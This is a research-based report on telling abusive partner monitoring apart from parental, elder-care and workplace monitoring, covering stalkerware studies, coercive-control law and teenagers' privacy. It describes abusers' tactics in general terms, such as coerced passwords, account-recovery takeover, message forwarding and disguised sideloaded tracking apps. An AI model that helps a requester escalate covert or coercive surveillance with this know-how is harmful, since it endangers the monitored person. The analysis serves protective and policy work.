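# Telling abusive monitoring apart from parental, elder-care and workplace monitoring

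## The same settings in care, employment and abuse

Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information about a person's location, communications, activity, spending or surroundings. Parents monitor children, adult children monitor parents with dementia, employers monitor staff, and abusive partners monitor the people they live with or used to live with. Little of this needs special equipment any more, because a phone can share its location, a banking app can send an alert for every purchase, and many door locks keep a log. The person setting up the monitoring only has to choose who else receives the information, and may well ask an AI assistant how to do it.

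This report calls that person the requester. The monitored person, whose information the arrangement collects, is usually absent from the conversation with the assistant. Because the definition requires monitoring to be ongoing, it excludes a wife who locates her husband's phone once after he leaves it in a taxi. A permanent location share is monitoring even if nobody looks at it for a month.

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating accounts, apps and devices itself. For example, an assistant that only answers questions can explain where to find the location-sharing switch, while an agent can change the setting. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, dates the arrival of production-ready agents to late 2024 and describes software that can run a whole desktop or browser for its user.

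Four requesters will serve as examples throughout:

- A mother has a 13-year-old who has begun travelling to school alone.
- A daughter looks after her father, who has dementia, lives by himself and has twice gone out at night.
- An employer issues phones to its delivery drivers.
- A husband asks about his adult wife.

None of the four is right or wrong simply because of their role. The mother may be a tyrant, and the wife may have asked her husband to follow her location because she has seizures. But some roles give more grounds for monitoring than others. A parent has authority over a child, a carer may have some legal authority over the parent they look after, and an employer has a claim on its own equipment. Being a husband gives a man no authority over his wife, so any justification for monitoring her has to come from her.

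### Six settings, and what they hand over

Each setting gives the requester some information and some power over the monitored person, and the two do not rise together.

Location sharing shows where a phone is and often where it has been, and can send alerts when the phone reaches or leaves a chosen place. A few weeks of this data reveal where someone works, which doctor and church they go to, and where a friend lives. The requester can then ask about every detour or turn up at any of these places.

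Account recovery details are the phone number or email address to which a service sends a code when someone forgets a password. They reveal almost nothing themselves, but they give more power than anything else on the list, because whoever receives the code can set a new password, read what is in the account and lock its owner out. The daughter needs that power to let her father back into his email when he locks himself out.

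Message forwarding sends copies of texts or emails to a second phone or mailbox. The requester sees what the monitored person writes and to whom, along with incoming messages such as appointment reminders, bank notices and sign-in codes. The requester also reads messages from other people who haven't agreed to be monitored. A requester who learns of the monitored person's plans in advance can interfere with them.

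With an indoor camera, the requester can see who is at home and what they are doing, and on many models can also listen and speak into the room. The monitored person loses the privacy people normally expect at home. A door-lock log reveals less, listing only times and perhaps which code opened the door, but it still shows when someone went out, when she came back and whether a visitor came. The app that displays the log can often also lock the door or cancel a code, which lets the requester control who can get into the house.

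Spending alerts show the shop, the amount and the time, so they also provide a rough record of location. The requester can question each purchase and, if he has rights over the account, lower a limit or freeze a card.

All four requesters can ask for all six, each with an unremarkable reason.

| Setting | Mother of a 13-year-old | Daughter of a man with dementia | Employer issuing phones | Husband asking about his wife |
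|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location sharing | The journey to school | He gets lost near home | Sending the nearest driver | Knowing she arrived safely |
| Account recovery details | A forgotten password | He locks himself out | A driver leaves the firm | She forgets her passwords |
| Message forwarding | Bullying by text | Scam messages | Customers writing to an absent driver | Keeping up with family appointments |
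| Indoor camera | Home alone after school | Falls in the kitchen | Theft from the depot | Watching the dog |
| Door-lock log | Whether the child got in | Going out at night | Who opened the depot | Whether the house is locked |
| Spending alerts | A pocket-money card | Fraud | Fuel cards | The joint budget |

A decent husband could sincerely give every reason in the last column, but an abusive one could give the same reasons or use a better one from another column.

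### Dual-use apps, stalkerware and coercive control

A dual-use app has a legitimate purpose but can also be used to spy on someone. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of Android's defences against stalkerware, gives the example of a find-my-phone app, which can locate a lost phone or track a partner.

*Information for media*, published by the Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of security companies and victim-support organisations, defines stalkerware as software that lets a remote user monitor activity on another person's device without that person's consent and without "explicit, persistent notification", in a way that may facilitate abuse. Unlocking the phone or entering the right password does not count as consent, which is sensible because a husband may well know his wife's passcode. The definition applies whatever the seller calls the product. The Coalition's *Defining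 the Problem of Stalkerware* explains that most stalkerware is sold as parental-control or anti-theft software, so the label is worthless as evidence and stalkerware has to be identified by its technical features.

Secrecy is a poor test for abuse, though, because abusive monitoring can also be open. Monitoring is covert when the requester has not disclosed it to the monitored person and does not intend her to notice it. A husband who openly makes his wife share her location and questions her about it every evening has installed no stalkerware and is not monitoring her covertly. His conduct falls under coercive control, a pattern in which one person dominates another's daily life through surveillance, isolation, threats or restriction.

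Controlling or coercive behaviour is a crime in England and Wales. Under the UK Government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), statutory guidance for police and other agencies, the behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect on the victim. The perpetrator must also know, or be someone who ought to know, that it will have that effect, and the two must have a personal connection. The guidance lists being monitored and having to report back among its examples of a serious effect, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* includes spyware and smart devices among the relevant means. Spouses, former partners and relatives count as personally connected, which includes both the husband and wife and the daughter and her father, but normally not an employer. The guidance also describes a defence for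 someone who believes that he or she was acting in the victim's best interests, evidently because lawmakers saw that a carer and a controller can do much the same things.

### Counting the apps

Researchers ran into this overlap when they tried to count the software. *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, published in 2018 by Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues, was the first study of the whole range of apps that an abuser could find and use. The team started with phrases an abuser might type into a search engine, such as a question about how to spy on a husband. They entered each phrase, collected the search engine's suggested queries, and entered those in turn until nothing new appeared or the set was large enough. After filtering out unrelated terms, they used the remaining queries to search Google's Play Store for three months and Apple's store for two weeks. A machine-learning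 classifier, trained on examples to recognise relevant apps, removed the clearly irrelevant ones, and people checked the rest.

The Play Store searches returned 14,461 apps, of which 2,473 counted as dual-use, according to the figures in a later survey that Chatterjee wrote with a different team. A few of the products the team found, mostly outside the official stores, were overt spyware. Most were dual-use. Chatterjee and colleagues sorted the apps in the stores into three groups:

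- Personal tracking covers tools for one's own phone: anti-theft apps, automatic call recorders, message backup.
- Mutual tracking covers find-my-friends and couple apps, where people follow one another.
- Subordinate tracking covers parental control and employee tracking.

The mother and the employer belong in the last group. The daughter doesn't clearly fit any group, since a father with dementia is not a friend sharing his position for convenience and is arguably not a subordinate either. The groups describe the relationship that the developer advertises, which may differ from the actual relationship between the two people. The researchers quote a forum user who wanted a hidden app for his wife's phone. The reply recommended an anti-theft product, a type of personal tracking app, from the ordinary app store.

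Some developers knew that abusers could use their apps. When members of Chatterjee's team posed as abusers and wrote to customer support, some companies went along with it and others warned them against it. Ads for certain apps appeared on searches about spying on a partner. The team still concluded that dual-use apps would and should stay in the stores, and that potential victims needed better detection tools. That seems right, because removing every app that an abuser could use would also remove the ones the mother and the daughter rely on.

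The later survey, *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022), extended the search beyond English. The team translated the queries with help from native speakers and ran them in 15 languages and 27 countries for 47 days in spring 2020. They collected 51,868 different apps, translated the descriptions into English, scored them with a classifier and then read a sample of 350 per language by hand. They found 854 distinct dual-use apps this way and estimated that the whole collection contained 3,988. About 28 percent of the 854 never appeared in an English search.

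The estimate is less reliable than its four digits suggest. The paper describes it as the 8,226 high-scoring apps multiplied by the classifier's average precision of 41.7 percent (the share of flagged apps that were dual-use), which comes to about 3,430. "Several thousand" is the safe reading, and the paper treats its figure as a lower bound because the classifier missed some dual-use apps.

The results are also hard to compare with those from 2018. Almansoori and colleagues broadened the definition to include vehicle trackers and apps that follow someone's social media activity; only 605 of their 854 apps would have qualified under the old one. Yet their estimate for English searches in eight countries was 1,120, less than half the 2018 figure for the United States alone, and 83 percent of the apps from 2018 had gone from the Play Store. The rule against stalkerware that Google added in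 August 2020 cannot explain the lower count, although Almansoori and colleagues partly credit it, because their crawl had finished in June. Google's earlier move against couple-tracking apps, which followed the 2018 team's report to the company, fits the timing better. A one-day repeat in February 2022 produced an estimate of 2,025.

Both studies therefore record what a shop stocked between 2018 and 2022. Newer reports measure other things. Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026) reports more than 34,000 users affected by stalkerware in 2024 and 2025, and 33 stalkerware families new to the company. Those are a security vendor's detections among its own customers, and they leave out anyone whose partner uses a family locator. Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* (2025), on a test of antivirus products, notes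 that the testers worked with 17 distinct stalkerware apps, slightly fewer than in 2020 and 2021. It suggests that either regulators have put pressure on the apps or stalkers have shifted to small Bluetooth trackers. If stalkers have shifted to trackers, the falling number of apps is a poor measure of how much stalking occurs.

The overlap persists. AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Detection Test 2025* (2025) notes that some of the tools it tested are presented as legal products for monitoring children or employees. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), a comparison of parental-control apps from inside and outside the official store, also treats the parental-control and stalkerware markets as overlapping.

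### What the setting leaves out

Almansoori and colleagues tested whether dual-use apps could be identified from their program files. They extracted the permissions that 1,333 apps request and the system functions they use, then trained several classifiers on this data. At best, 60 percent of the apps a classifier flagged were dual-use, and it missed 30 percent of the dual-use apps. When it was tuned to miss only 4 percent, most of the apps it flagged were not dual-use. One misclassified app was a lost-phone finder that only responds to claps and whistles. It requested more dangerous permissions than a real tracker did because it has to stop a thief from deleting the app.

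The test was hard because the sample contained only apps whose descriptions already looked suspicious. An assistant faces a harder problem, because the test covered only whether an app could spy on someone. Whether a particular installation is doing so depends on facts outside the program. According to the paper, a dual-use app behaves identically whether its user is honest or malicious. The same is true of a setting that came with the phone. *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), a study with 89 participants, found that many abusers' methods are technically unsophisticated and often need only the ordinary user interface.

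A daughter caring for a father with dementia and a husband controlling his wife could both ask, in the same words, for an alert whenever the front door opens after ten at night. The two cases differ in whether the monitored person knows about the alert, whether they agreed or are able to agree, what happens after the alert arrives, and what else the requester already controls. An assistant usually has only the requester's account of these facts, and the husband can falsely claim that he is caring for a father with dementia.

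Coercive control makes the difficulty worse because it is a pattern of behaviour, which is hard to recognise from a single request. Under UK Government guidance, police officers should look beyond the initial report and ask about the wider context. They can speak to the victim, neighbours and family, while the assistant can question only the requester.

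## How partners use monitoring to control

An abusive partner rarely needs to break into a phone, because living with its owner already gives access to it. For *A Stalker's Paradise*, Diana Freed and colleagues held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers, at five support centres in New York City. All the survivors were women, and all but one no longer lived with the abuser. They were recalling relationships bad enough to bring them to a support centre. The study counts how many participants raised a subject, and many of them were professionals describing their clients, so the counts don't show how common any behaviour is.

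The abuser often owned the victim's phone. Twenty participants described abusers buying the victim's device, and one survivor couldn't get the phone company to take her number out of her husband's name. Twenty-seven described abusers controlling accounts, frequently through a family phone plan whose bills list the victim's calls. Twenty-eight said that victims had shared passwords while the relationship was still good, to show they could be trusted. Some abusers later used threats to get new passwords. Others looked through an unlocked phone or guessed the answers to security questions, which isn't hard for someone who knows the family.

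The team also heard 47 accounts of abusers tracking a device through location services, including find-my-phone, friend-finding and parental tools. Only three cases involved confirmed spyware, though 15 participants suspected it. No participant had checked for it with antivirus software or similar tools, so the real number of spyware cases may be higher.

Partners commonly have access to each other's phones. For *Privacy or Transparency?* (2024), Doerfler, Turk and colleagues surveyed 531 people between November 2020 and March 2021. In 55 percent of the couples, each partner could get into the other's phone, and in 24 percent neither could.

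### From watching to restricting

Abusers' own accounts show more clearly what they do with the access. *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (Bellini, 2024) re-examined seven studies of 152 abusive partners in behaviour-change programmes, mainly in Britain and the United States. One man rang his wife to ask why she was late, and she hung up. He then put the family on a location-sharing app, which he described as "problem solved". Another said that such an app made it hard for his partner to give a different account of what she had been doing. A composite quotation, which Bellini assembled from several men's words, describes a home surveillance system that sent an alert every time the woman left the house.

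The alert gives a man control through the questioning that follows. He can ask his wife where she has been when he already knows, and treat any mismatch as a lie. If he questions her all evening after every trip, she will eventually stop going out, even if he never locks the door. Bellini found that some men combined the monitoring with a list of things their partner was allowed to do.

Abusers also restrict a victim's contact with other people. Participants told Freed and colleagues about abusers who read a victim's messages and then deleted friends they disapproved of, or wrote to her friends in her name to damage the friendships. One abuser pretended to be a survivor, contacted her potential employers and sabotaged the meetings she had arranged. Nine survivors said their abuser had found and deleted evidence of the abuse. A case worker said that an abuser who pays for the victim's phone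 can threaten to cut it off unless she obeys, and that her sick grandmother may have no other number for her.

Monitoring came up less often in Bellini's material than other abuse involving technology, with 27 disclosures compared with 56 of hurtful or threatening messages and 43 of smashed devices. But the men were speaking in front of programme staff and other men. They mostly admitted to conduct the group would tolerate, and often presented it as a single lapse. One man said he had destroyed his partner's laptop once, then admitted in a later session to destroying several.

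### When the monitored person knows

The wife on the family location app presumably knew about it and could probably have switched it off, but her husband would have noticed.

Disclosed monitoring becomes coercive when the monitored person knows how to stop it but is afraid of what will happen if she does. *A Stalker's Paradise* gives the example of an abuser who told his partner to give him her password or get out of his house. If a woman enters her password after such a threat, any app would treat that as permission. A lawyer in the same study described a client who put up with harassment because she thought reporting it would put her in more danger. A person may leave location sharing on for the same reason.

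In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) sensibly define intimate partner surveillance to include monitoring with or without the partner's knowledge. Notifications about monitoring do little for a partner who already knows she is being monitored.

In a survey by the security company Malwarebytes (2024), 43 percent of people in committed relationships said that a partner had pressured them to share logins, passcodes or locations. Seven percent said that the pressure had included a threat to break up or a threat of physical or emotional harm, but this figure combines two very different kinds of threat. NNEDV, an American network of domestic-violence organisations, advised on the survey. Its *New Report Highlights Trend in Sharing our Digital Lives* adds that half of those in committed relationships would find it difficult to disentangle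 their location from their partner's.

Men report this pressure too. According to Malwarebytes' *Men report more pressure and threats to share location and accounts*, 8 percent of men and 2 percent of women shared their location through apps only because their partner insisted. Malwarebytes' *Men also face more pressure and threats to share digital accounts*, apparently about the same research, gives a sample of 500 American adults. If half were men, those percentages represent about 20 men and 5 women, too few to be confident in the fourfold difference.

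### Couples who share willingly

Many couples are happy to share their locations. CivicScience's *How location sharing is shaping connectivity among Americans* reports that 41 percent of American adults currently share their location with at least one person, including 65 percent of those aged 18 to 29. In a survey covered by Global Dating Insights' *95% of U.S. couples use location sharing apps*, 73 percent of respondents believed location sharing increases trust, and 90 percent gave safety as a key reason for using it. PsyPost's *Why people share their smartphone location data with friends and family* reports that safety is the most common reason, followed by practical matters such as timing dinner. An assistant that treated every husband who asked about location sharing as an abuser would usually be wrong.

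People disagree about whether it's healthy for partners to share their locations. In a survey by Doerfler and colleagues, 58 percent of respondents called ongoing location sharing good or normal, and 42 percent called it problematic or toxic. Disapproval rose to 85 percent for checking a partner's location history. The researchers attribute the difference to consent, because people choose to share their location, while a partner checks their location history without permission. Consent probably explains most of the difference, but 74 percent also disapproved of a couples' tracking app that both partners use, so the word "tracking" may have put some people off. The team recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements and a paid survey site, and the sample doesn't represent the population.

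Respondents broadly agreed that access should be mutual and that both partners should consent. Mutual access is easier to check than consent, but it is weak evidence that monitoring isn't abusive. A husband who shares his own location gives up little if nobody questions him about it. Among 61 heterosexual respondents who reported one-sided access, the man had the access in 34 cases and the woman in 27, a difference that could easily be chance.

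It is hard to tell from outside whether a partner consents freely, because a contented wife and a frightened one can both truthfully tell a pollster that they share their location. *Global Dating Insights* also reports that 21 percent of respondents saw a refusal to share as a potential deal-breaker. People may end a relationship for any reason, but someone who shares to avoid being left is less willing than one might infer from the other percentages. *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms* (2026) criticises earlier research for treating information between partners as either shared or private, which leaves out the conditions attached to sharing it.

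Monitoring without consent is also common. Doerfler and colleagues analysed a 2019 survey commissioned by the antivirus company Norton, whose 2,050 respondents were roughly representative of the United States. A quarter of respondents under 35 had tracked a partner's location without consent. Men were more likely than women to have used an app to monitor a partner's messages or calls (15 percent against 6), while women were slightly more likely to have looked through a partner's phone (31 percent against 27).

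The figures are higher among people who have suffered partner abuse. *Patterns of Surveillance, Control, and Abuse Among a Diverse Sample* found that 57 percent of 246 survivors described surveillance. This percentage doesn't show how many monitored partners suffer abuse, which an assistant would need to know, and none of these surveys measures that.

### The reasons abusers give

Tseng and colleagues studied five online forums, three of them about infidelity, where people discussed how to monitor a partner. The forums held more than 200,000 posts, and the team read and categorised 750 threads. Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *So-called privacy breeds evil*, then analysed 556 stories of partner surveillance from infidelity forums. Some of the writers boasted, some gave advice on avoiding detection, and others wanted to know what to do next.

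The second study divides the change in a potential abuser's approach into four stages, which University of Lausanne's *Interdependent Privacy and Surveillance in Intimate Relationships* summarises:

1. **Setting expectations.** He believes that trust entitles him to see everything on his partner's phone.
2. **Change in attitude.** He can't confirm that she is trustworthy, or notices something different about her, and takes his first steps towards monitoring.
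3. **Escalation.** He looks for more tools and techniques. Alternatively, the monitoring tails off because he feels reassured or lacks the technical ability to go further.
4. **Reflection.** Only people who have stopped get this far. Some realise that they have violated their own values and delete what they collected.

Outside help can do the most damage at the third stage. If some people stop because they don't know how to continue, anyone who explains the next step removes that obstacle. Forum members did this for each other, with encouragement such as "keep snooping!", and an AI assistant could do it more patiently.

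The writers chose to post on forums about infidelity, so suspected cheating was bound to be the main reason they gave, and nobody can check their stories. But Doerfler and colleagues also found it to be the main reason in a much broader sample. Many people sympathise with this reason. Even if the suspicion is correct and the husband has a real grievance, he has no authority over his wife's phone.

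Safety is a harder justification to dismiss because it is also the most common honest reason for monitoring. One man in Bellini's study read about adults grooming children online and stopped his children from using social media, as a careful father might. He then extended the rule to his partner, saying that it wasn't safe for her either and that a man has to protect his family. Other men installed home security systems for the "protection" of their partners and children, and described partners who objected as ungrateful.

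A third group wanted proof of betrayal, which the University of Lausanne lists among the justifications for monitoring. A husband can easily present this as preparation for a divorce or custody hearing. Victims also need evidence for court, and some survivors in *A Stalker's Paradise* had been documenting their abuse before the abuser deleted their records. The source of the evidence helps distinguish the two, because a woman who saves threats from her own inbox doesn't need access to anyone else's account.

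A requester may also claim to be the victim. Men in Bellini's study talked far more readily about being targets of technology abuse than about committing it, and one said that his former partner had cloned his phone. Bellini had no way to verify this, and some of these men may have been telling the truth.

### What coercive-control law asks

In England and Wales, monitoring doesn't have to be secret to be part of the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which created the offence, says behaviour has a "serious effect" if it makes the victim fear on at least two occasions that the other person will use violence, or if it causes serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts her day-to-day activities. A wife who stops visiting friends because her husband questions her every night could meet the second test even if she knows about the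 monitoring app on her phone.

The best-interests defence requires more than a husband's claim that he was protecting his wife. His behaviour must also have been reasonable in all the circumstances, and the defence isn't available for behaviour that made her fear violence. The Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 names the conduct more explicitly, listing "controlling, regulating or monitoring" a partner's daily activities among the effects that make behaviour abusive. Prosecutors in Scotland don't have to prove that the behaviour caused harm.

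### After separation

Monitoring can continue after a victim leaves. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. Shared accounts can last into the third. At least seven survivors told Freed and colleagues that the abuser got into whatever new accounts they opened. The team also heard of at least ten cases in which an abuser gave a device to a child he shared with the victim, which let him monitor her new home. She may not be allowed to take the device away, because he has a legal right to contact the child.

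In *My ex-partner put spyware on my phone to track my every move*, an article for The Independent, Evans describes a woman who ended a short, abusive relationship in April 2024. Her former partner kept appearing near her, at her workplace, outside a leisure centre, and at a railway station after a journey she had booked at the last minute. A phone shop found monitoring software on her phone. She removed it, but the stalking continued. She has reported her former partner 35 times to three police forces.

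The Independent also obtained figures from 18 of the 44 police forces in England and Wales. Evans reports rises of 1,034 percent in coercive-control cases involving a GPS device and 896 percent in stalking reports since 2018, but does not make clear whether all the stalking reports involved GPS. The article does not give the final year or the number of cases, so a rise of 1,034 percent could mean an increase from 50 cases to 567 or from 5,000 to 56,700.

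It is also impossible to tell from the percentages whether behaviour changed or only the recording of it. The coercive-control offence was barely two years old at the start of 2018. In April 2023 an amendment in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 extended it to former partners who live apart, the people most likely to need a tracker. Police have also updated their training to cover how stalkers use technology, and officers who look for trackers will find more of them. The other 26 forces might show a different trend.

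These 18 forces now record far more cases involving a GPS device than they did. Cheap trackers such as Apple's AirTag, on sale since 2021, make a real increase in tracking plausible, but the rise in recorded cases doesn't establish one. The count may also miss cases in which a husband tracks his wife through the location sharing on her own phone.

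## Parents monitoring children

The mother of a 13-year-old may monitor her child's phone in ways that a husband may not monitor his wife's, because she is responsible for someone who can't yet handle every danger alone. That responsibility also limits her authority. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, about contraceptive advice for girls under 16, Britain's highest court held that parents' rights exist for the child's benefit and give way once the child understands a matter well enough to decide it. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child ties parental guidance to a child's "evolving capacities" and gives children their own right to privacy.

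Teenagers draw a similar line. Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026), in *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, surveyed 525 Dutch parents, each paired with a child aged 11 to 18. They cite earlier research in which adolescents accepted their parents' authority over safety and social rules more readily than over matters they considered personal. About a quarter of the children in their own survey said that location tracking was "not okay". The children objected less to parents checking grades or bank accounts. Although parents' authority shrinks as children grow up, parents tracked older teenagers' locations slightly more often than younger ones', presumably because a 17-year-old goes further from home, which can worry parents more.

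The age limits in data-protection law don't determine how much a parent may monitor a child. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) points out that the American law on children's online privacy covers only those under 13. EU rules require a parent's consent for children under 16, unless a country sets a lower age. Both govern what companies may collect, and neither gives parents the right to read everything their 12-year-old writes.

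### One request at four ages

Suppose a parent asks an assistant for help to see where their daughter is at all times and to read her messages.

At age 7, most of this monitoring is ordinary supervision. The phone belongs to the parent, the girl has few contacts, and she can't be expected to recognise an adult posing as a child. Limiting her to approved contacts would protect her better than reading her messages afterwards. The Digital Wellness Lab reports that 72 percent of parents of children aged 5 to 11 use controls to limit device time, 49 percent look at call records or texts, and 33 percent track their child.

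When the child is 13, following her journey to school is easy to justify if she knows about it. But her messages now contain her friends' secrets as well as her own, so the parent needs a more specific reason to read them, such as threats from a classmate or a stranger who wants to meet her. Even then, looking through one conversation together may be enough.

A 17-year-old may have a job, a boyfriend and medical appointments that she attends alone. She and her parents could reasonably agree that she will share her location, perhaps for late journeys home. Only a serious and present danger, such as a suicide threat or sexual exploitation, justifies reading her messages without her agreement. In a year she will have to manage without supervision, so she needs some practice.

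At 19 she is an adult, and even if the parent pays the bill, the parent has no more authority over her phone than the husband has over his wife's. She may choose to share her location, as many adults do. If a disability leaves her unable to make that decision, the parent's role depends on the law of capacity and guardianship.

These ages are only a guide, since a 17-year-old who has already been exploited may need closer supervision than a cautious 13-year-old. An assistant also can't verify the daughter's age, or that the requester has a daughter.

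### Restricting, locating and reading

Time limits and content filters can help protect a child from pornography, adult apps and using the phone all night without telling the parent anything about her. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes parental controls as effective against age-restricted material if parents set them up correctly, and harder to get around than age checks because the parent locks down the device itself. But Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023), in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, describe evaluations for the European Commission between 2013 and 2016 that found filters better at blocking pornography than other content, poor in languages other than English and prone to blocking innocent pages. Today's filters may do better. A child with a bad filter loses educational material, contact with friends and the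 chance to learn to limit herself.

Visible location sharing helps when a child gets lost, fails to arrive or needs collecting, but not when a bully reaches her through her phone. It also takes away her freedom to go somewhere without explaining it. Scientific American's *How GPS Tracking of Teens 24/7 Impacts Parent-Child Relationships* cites a 2023 study in which about half of American parents said they tracked their adolescents' location. Another 14 percent said they did but their child said they didn't, which the article takes as a sign of secret tracking. Some of it probably was secret, but when Boele's team asked 271 of their parent-child pairs again, they found mismatches in both directions. In 4 to 7 percent of pairs, the child was unaware of tracking that the parent reported, and in 3 to 12 percent, the child reported tracking that the parent denied.

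Reading private messages can reveal bullying, grooming or plans for self-harm that no filter or map would show. It also harms the child most, because she can no longer confide in anyone without her parent listening. Some apps reduce this harm by scanning for worrying words and alerting the parent only when one appears. Even so, in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, about a quarter of parents reported that their child trusted them less after an alert. The researchers warn that such a child may be slower to ask for help next time. Most parents would accept that risk for a warning of suicide, but it is a large risk to take to find out who likes whom.

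### Parental-control apps inside and outside the store

The choice of app can turn open monitoring into covert monitoring. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* compares 20 Android apps from Google's Play Store with 20 "sideloaded" apps, which users install from outside the official store. To find the sideloaded apps, Maier, Tanczer and Klausner searched Google for 15 phrases that a parent might use and went through the first 60 results for each. They found 132 tools, including 44 working Android apps that the Play Store didn't offer. After removing apps that led to another service on the list, they took the 20 with the most popular websites. For the Play Store apps, they searched the store for the same phrases and picked the most downloaded results.

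Between May and November 2024, researchers installed each app, imitated ordinary phone use for about half an hour, and recorded what the app sent over the internet. They also examined program files and read privacy policies.

| Finding | Sideloaded (20) | Play Store (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised the app's name | 17 | 0 |
| Average number of permissions that Android classes as dangerous | 21 | 11.8 |
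| Lacked any specialised parental feature, such as time limits | 5 | 0 |
| Had no privacy policy covering the app | 10 | 1 |
| Lacked standard encryption | 3 | None found |
| Average number of third-party trackers | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Two of the three apps without standard encryption sent sensitive data as plain text. The third used its own method, which other researchers have shown how to break, although the paper's abstract describes all three as unencrypted. The Play Store apps did worse on trackers, pieces of code that mostly report crashes and usage to other companies, so a store listing doesn't guarantee privacy.

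Only sideloaded apps offered to record keystrokes, capture the screen or switch on the camera remotely. Twelve of them advertised monitoring of dating apps, an odd feature to sell to parents because those apps don't admit anyone under 18. A teenager may lie about her age to join, but the more obvious customer is someone who is suspicious of an adult partner.

The researchers tested whether the apps resembled stalkerware by comparing each app's internet connections with the records in TinyCheck, a detection tool that women's shelters use. TinyCheck classed eight of the 20 sideloaded apps as stalkerware. A list from Echap, a collective that works against sexual violence, included 16 of the 20. Neither source explains its criteria in detail, and TinyCheck also flagged Life360, a family locator with over 100 million downloads from the Play Store. A match is therefore a reason for suspicion but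 does not prove that an app is stalkerware.

The disguises are stronger evidence. A parent with authority over a 13-year-old can tell her that the phone reports its location, and 17 of the Play Store apps had safeguards such as a permanent icon or regular reminders that monitoring was active. An app also doesn't need a disguise to keep a child from deleting it. Fifteen of the Play Store apps used a special permission, mainly to make themselves harder to remove, while appearing under their own names, as Google's rules require.

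The sample consists of prominent products, and nobody knows how many families use the sideloaded ones. If a parent uses one, the consequences for the child can last into adulthood, because only the account holder could exercise rights over the data, and none of the privacy policies gave the monitored child a way to see or delete her records after turning 18.

### Whether monitoring works

Stoilova and her co-authors reviewed 40 studies of parental controls found in a March 2021 search, 30 of which dealt with outcomes. Seventeen studies found benefits, such as less exposure to online risks, and 12 found no change. Six found that controls cut children off from useful opportunities, and eight found harm such as family conflict or distrust. A study could count in more than one of these groups. The counts don't measure the size of any effect, and the review gave small interview studies the same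 weight as surveys, so comparing 17 with eight doesn't show whether controls do more good than harm. The reviewers found little support for recommending parental controls on their own. *Parental Monitoring in the Digital Age* (2024), a handbook chapter, calls the evidence on parents' monitoring of media use "limited and inconclusive".

Surveys taken at a single moment are especially easy to misread. Boele and colleagues found no reliable link between tracking and teenagers' anxiety, depression or sense of being controlled. This is mildly reassuring about tracking location, grades and bank balances, but the survey didn't cover parents reading messages. Parents who tracked more also described themselves as more overprotective. Tracking may make parents more fearful, or fearful parents may track more.

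In *Parental Monitoring, Parent-Adolescent Communication, and Adolescents’ Trust in Their Parents in China*, Ying, Ma and colleagues (2015) surveyed 3,349 teenagers and found that those whose parents monitored them more also trusted their parents more. This does not show that monitoring builds trust. In *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025) explain that older research usually measured "monitoring" by asking how much parents knew, and parents know mainly what their children choose to tell them. If the Chinese survey measured monitoring in a similar way, the result may only mean that teenagers who trust their parents tell them more.

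Studies that follow the same children over time can at least show what came first. Aks's team describe one that followed 780 sixth-graders in rural communities for about two and a half years. Children whose parents made more effort at the start to find out about their lives had lower substance use at the end. What the parents learned accounted for only 15 percent of this association, and for 34 percent of the association with delinquency.

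Deterrence might explain the rest. A teenager who knows that her mother could check the map may stay out of trouble even if her mother never opens the app. That would favor visible monitoring, since a child can't be deterred by an app she doesn't know about. Unmeasured differences between families could also explain the rest. In another study that Aks's team review, more monitoring went with more substance use once the researchers held parents' knowledge constant, perhaps because worried parents ask more questions. All this research concerns parents' general efforts to keep informed, so its findings may not apply to tracking apps.

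Longitudinal studies conflict on whether teenagers become more secretive after feeling that their parents have invaded their privacy. Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023), in *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, questioned 289 teenagers at six-month intervals over a year and compared each one's answers with his or her own usual level. After feeling more invaded than usual, the teenagers told their parents less and hid more. Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues, in *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, used a similar method with 244 Dutch teenagers at three-month intervals and found that a rise in a teenager's sense of invasion didn't predict more secrecy later, although teenagers who generally felt more invaded did keep more secrets (a correlation of 0.65). Those who became more secretive felt less invaded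 afterwards, possibly because hiding things had worked.

The results might conflict because the studies took place in different countries or left different amounts of time between surveys. Both teams measured how invaded teenagers felt, regardless of what their parents had done, and neither team randomly assigned families to monitor or not. Nobody can be sure that an app will keep the mother's daughter safe, or that it will ruin their relationship. But the Chinese results do give the mother a reason to care how the monitoring feels to her daughter.

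### When the danger is at home

A father who is abusing his daughter can monitor her to avoid being caught. Her messages would show him whether she has told a friend, a teacher or a helpline, and her location would show whether she has gone to a clinic or a police station. He could then punish her or invent an explanation before anyone intervened. His authority exists for her benefit, so it can't justify this monitoring.

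The coercive-control offence in England and Wales doesn't cover a parent's behaviour towards a child under 16, which falls under child-cruelty law. An assistant therefore can't apply the legal test for partners to the parent of a 13-year-old. It can still notice when a request goes beyond protection, for example when a father wants to know what his daughter has been saying about him.

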